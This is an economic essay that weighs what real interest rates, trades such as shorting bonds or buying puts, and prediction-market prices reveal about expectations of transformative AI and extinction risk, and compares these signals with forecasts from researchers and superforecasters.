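Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes a disaster in which an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. National statistics would record a boom. The gains go to people who own private stakes in AI companies, including founders of companies that don't exist yet. Ordinary investors can't buy those stakes, so they buy publicly traded AI shares as partial insurance. If a breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost roughly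 twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything after the preface, where he points out a mistake in one of the later results. The effect on interest rates is easy to check, though. Chen sets γ at 4, so if a breakthrough cuts consumption to 75% of its old level, an extra dollar is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times as much. A safe bond that still pays after the breakthrough is therefore insurance too, and a 1% yearly chance of such a breakthrough lowers *r* by about 2.1 percentage points.

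As with other disasters that people survive, the effect depends heavily on γ. With γ at 1, *r* would fall by only about 0.3 points. A higher γ makes the fall larger in Chen's model because the household that prices the bonds gets poorer, whereas in Chow and colleagues' argument it gets richer, so a higher γ makes the expected rise in interest rates larger.

### New goods and status

Chow and colleagues accept that new goods or a concern for status could break the link between growth and interest rates. Nicholas Decker, who raised the new-goods objection on Marginal Revolution, argues that interest rates could even fall as AGI approached. Televisions, for example, have become better as well as cheaper. If AI greatly improves the things people can buy, a dollar might bring more satisfaction later than it does now, so people would save more.

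Better quality alone raises the value of an extra dollar only if γ is below 1. If everything a person buys becomes twice as good, an extra dollar brings her twice as much enjoyment, but she is already enjoying twice as much, so she needs the extra less. With γ at 1, the two effects cancel. With γ at 2, the doubling in quality halves the value of an extra dollar, while with γ at 0.5 it raises that value by 41%.

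Decker's argument is stronger for goods that meet needs money couldn't meet before. A woman who already owns a house and a car gains little from another $1,000, until a new treatment offers her an extra month of healthy life for that price. Chow and colleagues cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep marginal utility high no matter how rich people become.

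The status argument requires more extreme preferences. Suppose everyone consumes $100,000 a year but enjoys only the part above 90% of the average, which is $10,000. If growth triples everyone's consumption, they enjoy $30,000, and with γ at 1 an extra dollar is worth a third as much as before, just as it would be if nobody cared about status. The effect on interest rates disappears only if people care about nothing except the gap between themselves and others, and growth leaves that gap unchanged. Few people are likely to have such preferences.

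### Whose expectations set the rate?

In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish anticipated the objection that AI might enrich only a small elite in Silicon Valley. They replied that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth, so the few who expected to become extremely rich would dominate that average. They also argued that an economy couldn't grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

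Whether the first reply works depends on how much wealth the future winners own today. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, and *m* is 0 for AI founders and 3 for workers. The 30-year rate then rises only if the founders own more than two thirds of all wealth. If they own 80%, the weighted average of *m* is 0.6, and the rate rises by 0.14 percentage points. If they own half, the average is 1.5, and the rate falls by 0.16 points. Someone who will found a successful AI company in 2035 may have almost no wealth now, and so almost no weight in the average.

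A weighted average also describes a market poorly when some people can't borrow. In this example, the founders think the bond is worth 90% of the price it would have without AI, and the workers think it's worth 120%. The founders will sell their bonds to the workers. Once they have none left, they can push the price down further only by borrowing, and banks may refuse to lend against wealth the founders don't have yet. If so, the workers set the price, and the rate falls by 0.6 points.

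Chow and colleagues discuss such limits in their later paper, where the interest rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. They conclude that faster growth still raises the rate. But one of their formulas divides by a number that measures how this person's income changes as the economy's income rises, so faster growth raises *r* only if that number is positive. If AI increased total income while cutting her wages, the number would be negative and faster growth would lower *r*. This is essentially the case Maresca later models.

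Their argument about 30% growth is more convincing. At that rate, the economy is almost 14 times as large after ten years. If workers start with 60% of all consumption, their share has to fall below about 4% before they're worse off than they were at the start. At Maresca's 11%, the economy is only 2.8 times as large, and workers are worse off once their share falls below 21%. But workers might not keep even 4%. If AI did all human work, their share would depend on what they owned and what governments gave them.

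### Extinction could still be hidden

Extinction risk still affects interest rates in all of these models, because safe assets, new goods and a better position than one's neighbours are of no use to the dead. Chow and colleagues find that a higher risk of death raises *r* in every type of model they review, including those in which growth has no effect. Chen's insurance motive weakens as the risk of extinction rises, because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect. Kung, Lustig and Paron's accounts imply that extinction would greatly reduce the value of government debt, since all of its present value depends on budget surpluses after 2055.

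We observe only the combined effect on interest rates of all the AI futures investors consider. Suppose extinction makes up a share *x* of those futures and makes a dollar worthless, while in the rest a dollar is worth *m* times its normal value. The average value of a dollar is (1 − x)m times normal. The table shows how a 20% chance of transformative AI within thirty years would then change the 30-year rate.

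| Value of a dollar if people survive (m) | No extinction | Extinction in 15% of AI futures | Extinction in 50% of AI futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.74 points | +0.74 points | +0.74 points |
| 1 | 0 | +0.10 points | +0.35 points |
| 3 | −1.12 points | −0.90 points | −0.32 points |

In the right-hand column, investors see a 10% chance of extinction, the same as the researcher in the earlier example. If *m* is 3 for survivors, the 30-year rate is still lower than it would be without AI. The rate would rise only if extinction made up more than two thirds of the AI futures. We therefore can't use a low rate to infer that investors think extinction is unlikely unless we also know how they expect their own incomes to change if they survive.

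If *m* were 1, growth would have no effect on interest rates, so any rise due to AI would reflect extinction risk alone. That would make it easier to check extinction estimates against rates. If Decker is right that new goods keep money valuable, but not so valuable that *m* exceeds 1, his objection makes interest rates a worse test of growth forecasts but a better test of extinction forecasts.

Yields fell around AI releases, but we can't tell from this which model is right. Maresca's later model, Caballero's long-run result and the argument about government debt can all explain why good AI news lowered yields. Economists proposed some of these explanations after seeing yields fall, so the fact that they fit the data isn't much of a test. Share prices offer a partial check, since Chen and Caballero both connect AI optimism or fear with expensive AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi found that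 the S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as usual around releases. They also point out that none of the explanations clearly accounts for why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases.

It is unclear whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower real interest rates overall. Extinction risk on its own should raise them, and so should explosive growth that makes most savers much richer, unless new goods keep an extra dollar as valuable to them as before. Growth that leaves the people who buy safe bonds poorer should lower rates. Today's rates are good evidence that investors don't expect widely shared growth of 30% within the next decade, but rates could be the same if investors expected AI to take their jobs and saw some chance that it would kill them.

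## Can anyone profit by correcting an interest rate that ignores AI?

An interest rate reflects what the best-informed people know only if they can gain by trading on that knowledge. The usual reason for thinking they can is the *efficient-market hypothesis*, which holds that the price of a bond or share already reflects all public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market regularly. Chow and colleagues defend a modest version, in which any given price is almost certainly wrong but nobody knows in which direction, because anyone who did would buy or sell until the mistake was gone.

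Chow and colleagues also estimated how overpriced US government bonds would be if markets were wrong about AI. A bond's *duration*, measured in years, is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. At the end of 2022, private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, with an average duration of 4 years. If yields should have been 3 points higher, as Cotra's forecast implied, the bonds were overpriced by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left account for slightly over half of that, which they rounded down to $1 trillion.

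Traders couldn't collect the whole $1 trillion, because a trader profits only on the bonds she has bet against, and only if their price falls while her bet is open. But a thousandth of it would be $1 billion, which is plenty of motivation. Chow and colleagues suggest two ways to try to earn it.

### Borrowing to spend now

Someone who expects AI to bring extinction or enormous wealth can take out a long loan and spend the money now, while it's still useful to her. By the time the loan is due, she expects to be either dead or so rich that repaying it is easy. This works even if nobody else ever agrees with her. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow this way to pay for AI safety research.

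The difficulty is finding a lender. The US government can borrow for 30 years without collateral at about 3% above inflation. A bank will give an individual a 30-year mortgage, but it requires the house as collateral and payments from the first month, whereas this trade works best if most of the repayment comes late.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who doesn't expect extinction, is one willing lender. He paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI will kill everyone, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). That is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, higher than any in Chow and colleagues' data. In a second bet, Caplan stands to double his money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Bet On It, 2026).

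Caplan adds that he has never met a "doomer" who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair point about people who expect to die within a few years. But if money would otherwise earn nothing, agreeing to repay twice the amount borrowed makes sense only if the borrower sees at least a 50% chance of extinction before the debt is due. A researcher who sees a 10% chance by 2050 should accept an annual interest rate only about 0.4 percentage points higher than she otherwise would, and few banks lend to individuals at close to the government's rate.

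### Betting that bonds will fall

The other trade is to sell long-term bonds *short*. The trader borrows a bond from its owner through a broker, sells it, and hopes to buy it back later at a lower price. In the meantime she pays the owner a fee and any interest the bond pays. She also has to leave collateral with the broker, and add more if the price rises. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said publicly that he made this kind of bet against 30-year government bonds.

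Chow and colleagues say that a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of 20 years would lose 60% of its value if real rates rose by 3 percentage points. Multiplying the duration by the rise in rates gives that figure, but this rule of thumb overstates the loss here because each further rise takes a percentage off an already lower price. The loss would be closer to 45%.

Anyone who followed this advice has probably made money. The 30-year real rate rose by 1.36 points between the end of 2022 and August 2026, which would reduce the price of such a fund by nearly a quarter. But inflation and government borrowing may well have caused most of that rise, so a trader could have profited while being wrong about AI.

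### What are the winnings worth?

A trader would have little use for her winnings if AI brought either extinction or unlimited wealth. Suppose an investor is sure that AI will transform the world in 2036. A bet that pays out then is worth little to her, so she would do better to spend more now by retiring early and traveling. If 10,000 people like her each spend an extra $200,000 a year, they withdraw $2 billion a year from saving. That is about 0.01% of the $17 trillion in bonds, which would hardly move interest rates.

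This undermines the main reason for consulting a market instead of a survey. A well-informed trader can usually move a price far more than one respondent can move a survey average, because she keeps betting until the price is right. If informed traders have no reason to bet, the interest rate changes only when millions of savers decide to save less. The rate then resembles a wealth-weighted survey of savers, most of whom have probably never tried to estimate the chance of transformative AI.

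Professional investors have little reason to estimate the chance of the world ending. A commenter on the appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that firms pay analysts to find shares that will rise, but nobody pays them to work out whether that chance is 1% or 10% so that clients know whether to spend their savings now.

Chow and colleagues reply that a trader can profit before any catastrophe, when other investors change their minds and rates rise. She would miss out only if AI killed everyone before the market reacted. They think anyone who refuses the bet for that reason must believe both that AI will take over very suddenly and that investors will be remarkably slow to notice.

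The reply is convincing if several years of rapid growth or alarming accidents come first. But it makes the trade a bet on when other people will change their minds, and waiting costs money. Suppose a trader shorts $100 of the 20-year fund, and holding the position costs her $2 a year after counting the interest on her collateral. If real rates jump by 3 percentage points, she makes $45 minus the holding costs to date. If they haven't moved by the date in the table, she gives up and loses only the holding costs.

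| Years until rates jump | Cost of waiting | Profit if they do | Chance of a jump needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $43 | 4% |
| 5 | $10 | $35 | 22% |
| 10 | $20 | $25 | 44% |
| 20 | $40 | $5 | 89% |

After a ten-year wait, she has made $25 on a $100 position, or 2.3% a year. She needs a 44% chance of the jump to break even. The jump happens only if other investors react in time, which may be much less likely than transformative AI itself. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI in about ten years, but that investors will see it coming in only half of those cases. Her chance of being paid is then 30%, so she shouldn't make the bet, even though she is far more convinced about AI than most investors.

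The trade looks better if opinion shifts gradually, because the investor can collect some of the profit early. The holding cost can also be lower than $2, or even negative when short-term interest rates are above long-term ones. But another commenter on Chow and colleagues' post doubted that many people would want to end up with "8-figure assets but 3 years left of (normal) life".

### Do believers have enough money?

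In 2023, critics of the post also argued that people who took transformative AI seriously controlled too little money to affect prices. One wrote that almost no traders had considered how likely transformative AI was, and that the few who had couldn't have moved the market by betting everything they had. Another reader replied that there would still be a profit to be made, which gives somebody a reason to look for it. A third said that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and find backers with hundreds of millions of dollars.

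Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Chow and colleagues had thanked for comments on their post, did find such backers. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) describes his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, which then had $1.5 billion. According to Calcalist, the fund's portfolio of publicly traded shares had reached about $16 billion by July 2026, when it lost 67% of its value in a month. The Free Press puts the fund's total loss at roughly $35 billion in two weeks, a figure that must include other holdings. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund faced *margin calls* (demands for more collateral). It had to unwind most of its positions, and the hedge fund Citadel bought some of them.

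Aschenbrenner may still turn out to be right about AI, but his fund had to sell because AI shares fell for a few weeks. A trader who borrows heavily to bet against bonds runs the same risk of having to close the position before the forecast can be proved right.

It's no longer plausible that people who expect transformative AI are too poor to correct the interest rate. NextDraft's *The Ante Establishment* (2026) quotes an estimate that AI-linked companies gained $27 trillion in value over three years, which is more than the value of all the bonds in Chow and colleagues' calculation. If people who expect transformative AI own just 2% of that gain, they have an extra $540 billion. But many of them keep it in AI shares, because they expect the shares to earn more than a bet against bonds. Some may have sold bonds to buy the shares, which would raise yields a little. Otherwise, their money has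 little direct effect on the interest rate.

### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect an AI disaster should bet on a fall in share prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he listed ten excuses he had heard from effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. They included "I don't know when the world is going to end" and "what do I need money for?" He argued that market prices are a kind of referendum on predictions of doom and offer them basically no support.

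He gave more specific advice in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He said worriers should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on *put options* and keep the rest of their money invested as usual. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put with the right to sell at 60 within the next year costs 50 cents. If the index drops to 50, the put is worth $10, or 20 times its price. If there is no crash, the owner loses only the 50 cents she paid, so she can't face a margin call.

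Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. For Chivers, a bet against shares would probably lose in the first case and be useless in the second. Cowen argued that most bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe, when the owner of a put option could sell it at a profit. Others objected that AI might take over before anyone noticed. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen called it absurd to be so sure of a coming disaster while assuming that the mounting evidence would persuade hardly anyone else.

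He is right that puts solve the problem of unlimited losses, but whether they're worth buying depends on how worried the buyer is. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2050 and thinks half of those futures include an earlier crash that other investors don't expect. That adds about 0.2 percentage points to her estimate of the yearly chance of a crash. If a put pays 20 times its price in a crash, the added chance raises her expected payoff by about 4 cents for every dollar she spends. Sellers could easily charge more than that for taking the risk, so she can reasonably decline to buy.

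A person who sees an 80% chance of extinction within ten years has a harder time explaining why she doesn't buy puts. If the market crashes before extinction in half of those futures, the added chance of a crash is about 5% a year, and each dollar spent on puts brings in an extra dollar on average. She should probably take Cowen's advice unless she expects almost no warning, or expects AI companies' profits to hold share prices up until the end.

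Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the investment advice he has heard from safety advocates is mostly optimistic about shares, and that their tip to buy Nvidia paid off well. Cowen gives little credit for such bets, because someone who owns shares can expect a normal return even if she is completely wrong about AI.

Cowen suspects that people worried about AI don't buy puts because they don't really think it will be that bad. Willingness to bet is a useful test of sincerity for extreme estimates. If a funded researcher estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe but won't risk $5,000 on a bet that her own estimate makes attractive, she may not fully believe it. If her estimate is 10%, we can infer almost nothing from her refusal. Either way, we don't learn how dangerous AI is, since she could be sincere and mistaken.

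### How markets met earlier dangers

Investors have failed to see a catastrophe coming even when they could have profited from doing so. Before 1914, the editors of *The Economist* thought it "obvious" that a major European war would push up interest rates, because governments would have to borrow heavily, as Ferguson recounts in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (2005). Yet Ferguson (2006) found that investors in the London bond market were slow to recognise the danger in 1914. He preferred the growing separation of national bond markets to other explanations for why bond prices had become less sensitive to politics, such as the gold standard and closer financial ties between countries, but he concluded that even this couldn't account for the London market's behaviour.

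A Serbian nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. According to History News Network, the financial press didn't consider the possibility of war until 22 July. Some shareholders reacted sooner. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from WWI about "markets" ability to see the future* (2014) notes that American railroad and industrial shares fell 15% in the month after the assassination and that the Vienna stock market crashed on 13 July, but most other investors stayed calm. When they finally panicked, exchanges around the world closed. The London exchange, which by then was trading a third of the world's securities according to the London Review of Books, didn't reopen until the end of the year.

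Low interest rates in the summer of 1914 were therefore poor evidence of safety, although investors may have had good reason to think war unlikely, since earlier crises had passed without one. These investors also had more incentive to judge the risk correctly than anyone betting on extinction, because most of them would survive the war and still need money. The closures are also a problem for Cowen's argument, because a trader who had bet on a crash in July had to collect before the exchange shut, or she might have waited months.

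The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer parallel to extinction, but its evidence is harder to interpret. One study found larger falls in the shares of companies exposed to Soviet missiles. Chow and colleagues explain that it used intelligence assessments that were secret at the time, so investors seem to have worked out for themselves which companies were in danger. The result also depends on the disaster being partial, because extinction would have wiped out every company.

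The other study of the crisis used daily share prices from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and it may be right that investors were calm. But an investor who sold her shares that October would have held dollars instead, which would have been just as useless if everybody died. She would have gained only by spending the money within days. A steady share price during a short crisis could therefore mean either that investors weren't afraid or that they feared something selling couldn't protect them from.

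Early 2020 is the best case for Cowen's advice. Commenters on Chow and colleagues' post disagreed about how well investors had responded to the coronavirus. American share prices didn't start to crash until 20 February, nearly a month after some people began warning about the virus. A few of those people bought puts and made large profits. Defenders of the market replied that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. They also recalled a forecasting tournament in mid-January in which only one participant thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

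On either account, investors were at most a few weeks late, a short delay compared with the thirty years of a long-term bond. The early buyers of puts profited because case counts soon convinced everyone else, and because they survived to spend the money. They also had to sell before the market recovered, since anyone who bought the S&P 500 on the day the crash began was about 20% ahead by January 2023. An AI disaster that spread as visibly as the virus could reward traders who predicted it, and their bets would then move prices in advance. If the first undeniable sign came only days before the end, even a trader who had been right for years would find no buyers and have nothing to spend the money on.

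## How do prediction-market probabilities compare with researchers' estimates?

Prediction markets avoid one problem with interest rates because each contract has a specified event and deadline. On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money exchanges, traders can bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* shows that in April 2026 Polymarket's price implied a 16% chance of an announcement before 2027. A few months earlier, The Information reported prices of 11% to 15% on the two exchanges. The undated Kalshi prices in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* imply a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

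These contracts pay out if OpenAI announces that it has built AGI. They would pay nothing if Google built AGI first, or if OpenAI built it and kept quiet. They would pay in full if OpenAI announced AGI early, using its own definition. Not much money is at stake either. Struct counted about 6,250 traders and $2.29 million of trading across all of Polymarket's contracts tagged as AI.

Manifold and Metaculus have broader questions, but nobody on either site risks real money. Manifold users trade with a play currency, and in May 2026 the price in the market *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was 15%, with 305 traders. Metaculus users earn scores instead. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 of them gave an even chance that the first general AI system would arrive by November 2030.

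The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moves a lot. It was July 2032 in August 2025 and February 2033 by June 2026, then moved more than two years earlier within a few months. A researcher's forecast that looked early in June could therefore look typical by the autumn, even if she hadn't changed it.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same question and rules as Metaculus, but its 23 traders expect the system in 2036. Manifold reports an average date, and a few people who expect AGI in 2080 can make the average years later while hardly changing the median.

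### What counts as general AI?

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 in a provisional estimate on 25 November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Manifold's traders give 15% for the same deadline, but their question requires a system that can perform "any intellectual task that a human being can", while Legg's Minimal AGI need only do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

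If Legg thought a system meeting his standard by 2028 had a one-in-four chance of also meeting Manifold's, he would give Manifold's event a probability of about 16%, and there would be no disagreement to explain. Without his actual estimate of that chance, we can't use the 50-point gap to judge whether working at an AI company makes him overconfident.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition when it questions AI experts and *superforecasters*, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It asks about a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

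The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036. But a system could pass every test in the Metaculus question and still be worse at accounting than a good accountant, or too expensive to use.

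Safety researchers often forecast something narrower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, discusses a model that predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This could happen many years before AI outperforms good lawyers and doctors, so someone could expect the Automated Coder soon and still agree with the panel about 2050.

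Even the same people give very different dates when the wording of the question changes. *The case for AGI by 2030* mentions a survey in which AI experts gave a 25% chance that by 2032 AI would be able to do all tasks better than a human, but expected the automation of all jobs to take much longer.

### The persuasion tournament and its successor

Asking everyone the same question removes this problem. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions. The tournament ran for four months, and the organisers wanted persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants first worked alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

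The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The two groups debated for four months, but their estimates barely converged.

Both groups answered the same question and neither number is a market price, which rules out two of the four parts of a benchmark gap. The difference of 2.6 percentage points must therefore come from information and reasoning or from funding bias. To separate those, we would need to compare experts who have safety grants with equally knowledgeable experts who have none.

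The superforecasters' record on AI is too weak to treat their 0.38% estimate as the right answer. In the tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that the superforecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT, got the growth of computing power badly wrong, and had earned their reputations mostly on near-term political events. These are good reasons to distrust their timelines, but forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

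In 2025 the institute began a regular survey of experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Even so, AI has improved at software tasks faster than the panel expected. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

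Superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts do. They expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030, and they also give an earlier date for AGI. If working on AI made people exaggerate how fast it is progressing, we'd expect the experts to give the earlier dates.

### How close are the closest matches?

For catastrophe, Metaculus is more useful than the real-money exchanges, because nobody could collect on a winning bet on human extinction. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) asks Metaculus users about extinction from any cause, and the median in November 2025 was 1%. The median in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* is also 1%. For economic effects, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) appears beside a related forecast, which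 gives an even chance that the world economy will grow by 30% in a single year by January 2055.

The table pairs these figures with the closest estimates from safety-funded researchers, company leaders and superforecasters. Cotra's number is implied by Chow and colleagues' smoothed version of her 2022 forecast.

| Market or platform | Event and deadline | Figure | Closest estimate | Do the questions differ? |
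|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (real money, undated) | OpenAI announces "that they have attained AGI" before 2028 | 26% | Legg, company leader: 65% for Minimal AGI before 2028 | **Yes.** Kalshi's contract pays only if OpenAI makes an announcement |
| Manifold (play money, 305 traders, May 2026) | AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human being can", announced before 2028 | 15% | Legg: 65% for Minimal AGI before 2028 | **Yes.** Legg's standard is what people can typically do |
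| Metaculus (scores, 1,900 forecasters, second half of 2026) | One system that can "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" and several other tests | Even chance by November 2030 | Superforecasters: 2047, if before 2100, for AI that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" | **Yes.** The superforecasters' system must do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost |
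| Metaculus (scores, 114 forecasters, October 2025) | World GDP reaches 130% of its highest level in any earlier year | Even chance by January 2055 | Cotra, safety-funded researcher: 63% for transformative AI by 2052 | **Yes.** Transformative AI includes extinction, and one fast year is enough on Metaculus |
| Metaculus (scores, 168 forecasters, second half of 2026) | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% | FTX Future Fund, safety funder: 15% | **Yes.** The fund set no five-year limit and also counted survivors whose future is ruined |
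| Metaculus (scores, 1,700 forecasters, November 2025) | Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | Superforecasters in 2022: 1%. Experts in 2022: 6% | **Slightly.** The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction |

Most of the difference between the FTX Future Fund's 15% and Metaculus' 1% could come from how Metaculus combines its forecasts, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that a safety funder exaggerated the danger. In October 2024, when 70 people had answered Metaculus' question about extinction after AGI, the median was 1% and the mean was 13.2%. If 60 of them had answered 1%, the other ten would have had to average about 86% to produce that mean, but the median would still be 1% if those ten had answered 2%.

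A betting market would probably produce a price closer to the mean of these opinions. In a standard model, if traders have equal wealth and bet to make it grow as fast as possible, the price equals their average belief. The same 70 people could therefore produce 1% on a forecasting platform and about 13% in a market, if they expected to be able to collect their winnings. It isn't obvious which number is the better benchmark. Ten people who typed 86% as a protest would distort the mean, but if they had thought hard about the question, the median would discard most of what they know.

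*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticizes Metaculus' extinction forecasts for seeming to contradict one another. When the paper was published, one question gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100. Depending on how the answers were combined, a set of linked questions implied either a 12.16% or a 3.66% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%.

More recent forecasts are more consistent with each other. Forecasters gave a 35% chance that the population will fall by a tenth within some five-year period by 2100. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasts gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the three gives a 2.6% chance of an AI catastrophe that large. But a 95% fall would still leave about 400 million people, and forecasters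 gave only a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years. Multiplying by this gives about a 0.6% chance of extinction from AI, which is compatible with the 1% forecast for extinction from all causes.

A journalist could therefore quote the Metaculus estimate of AI risk by 2100 as 2.6% if she meant near-extinction, or 0.6% if she meant extinction. A researcher's estimate of 3% would be close to the first number but five times the second.

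### Why do Metaculus and bond prices disagree?

The benchmarks conflict on whether AI will soon transform the world. On Metaculus, the median forecast for *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023 and was 96% in November 2025, with 2,800 forecasters. But Chow and colleagues interpreted bond prices in 2023 as showing that investors rejected the prospect of transformative AI within ten years. Even if AI explains the entire rise in the 30-year real rate since then, investors have added only a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2056.

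Much of this conflict comes from how the parity question defines human-level AI. Under the rules reproduced in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, three interviewers set a two-hour exam for an AI and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, and choose questions that favour the humans. An AI could pass this exam without having much effect on the economy. Manifold's 32 traders gave a 74% chance that an AI will pass it before 2030.

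In October 2025, Metaculus users also gave a 58% chance that the world economy will grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. If passing the exam counts as human-level AI, the chance of such growth by 2055 is about 96% × 58%, or 56%. This is close to the 50% chance that forecasters gave when asked for the date directly.

Metaculus and the bond market originally differed by 62 percentage points (96 − 34). Replacing the exam with fast growth removes 40 of those points, or almost two thirds.

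The remaining 22 points could also come from a difference in definition. One year of 30% growth is enough to meet the Metaculus criterion, but if growth then returned to normal, a later bond payment would keep about 78% of its value with γ at 1. A 56% chance of that would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the 30-year rate, which has risen by 1.36 points since the end of 2022. If growth instead stayed at 30% for decades, *m* would be close to 0 and the same 56% chance would add about 2.7 points, twice the actual rise. So the two benchmarks conflict only if Metaculus users expect the fast growth to last, which the question doesn't cover.

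Metaculus' growth forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. In *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, the median forecast for the fastest year of this century is 11.3%, with only a 25% chance that it will exceed 28.9%. That puts the chance of a year of 30% growth before 2100 below 25%, while the other question implies a 50% chance by 2055. The lower figure is well within what the 30-year rate allows, so anyone who relied on it would find no conflict with bond prices.

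Nobody on Metaculus can profit by betting against such a contradiction, and both numbers came from small groups, of 52 and 114 people. Andrews and Farboodi found similarly low participation in June 2026, when 144 forecasters had answered the question on 30% growth and more than 1,900 had answered the one on general AI. Relatively few people answer the questions that would be easiest to compare with an interest rate.

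Parity looks slightly less certain if we use the mean. In October 2024, the median answer to Anthony's question was 97.5%, but the mean was 83.2%. Multiplying the mean by 58% gives a 48% chance of fast growth, which is 14 points above the limit from the 30-year rate, compared with 22 points using the median.

Manifold's growth forecasts are harder to reconcile with bonds. In mid-2025, Manifold's question *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* stood at 25%, and one with a 2043 deadline stood at 45%. The rise in the 10-year real rate is consistent with an added chance of such growth by 2036 of at most 8%, if the growth lasts and makes the bond's payment nearly worthless. But the 25% came from 44 people trading play money, so it is weak evidence that bond investors are wrong.

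### Which way does each group lean?

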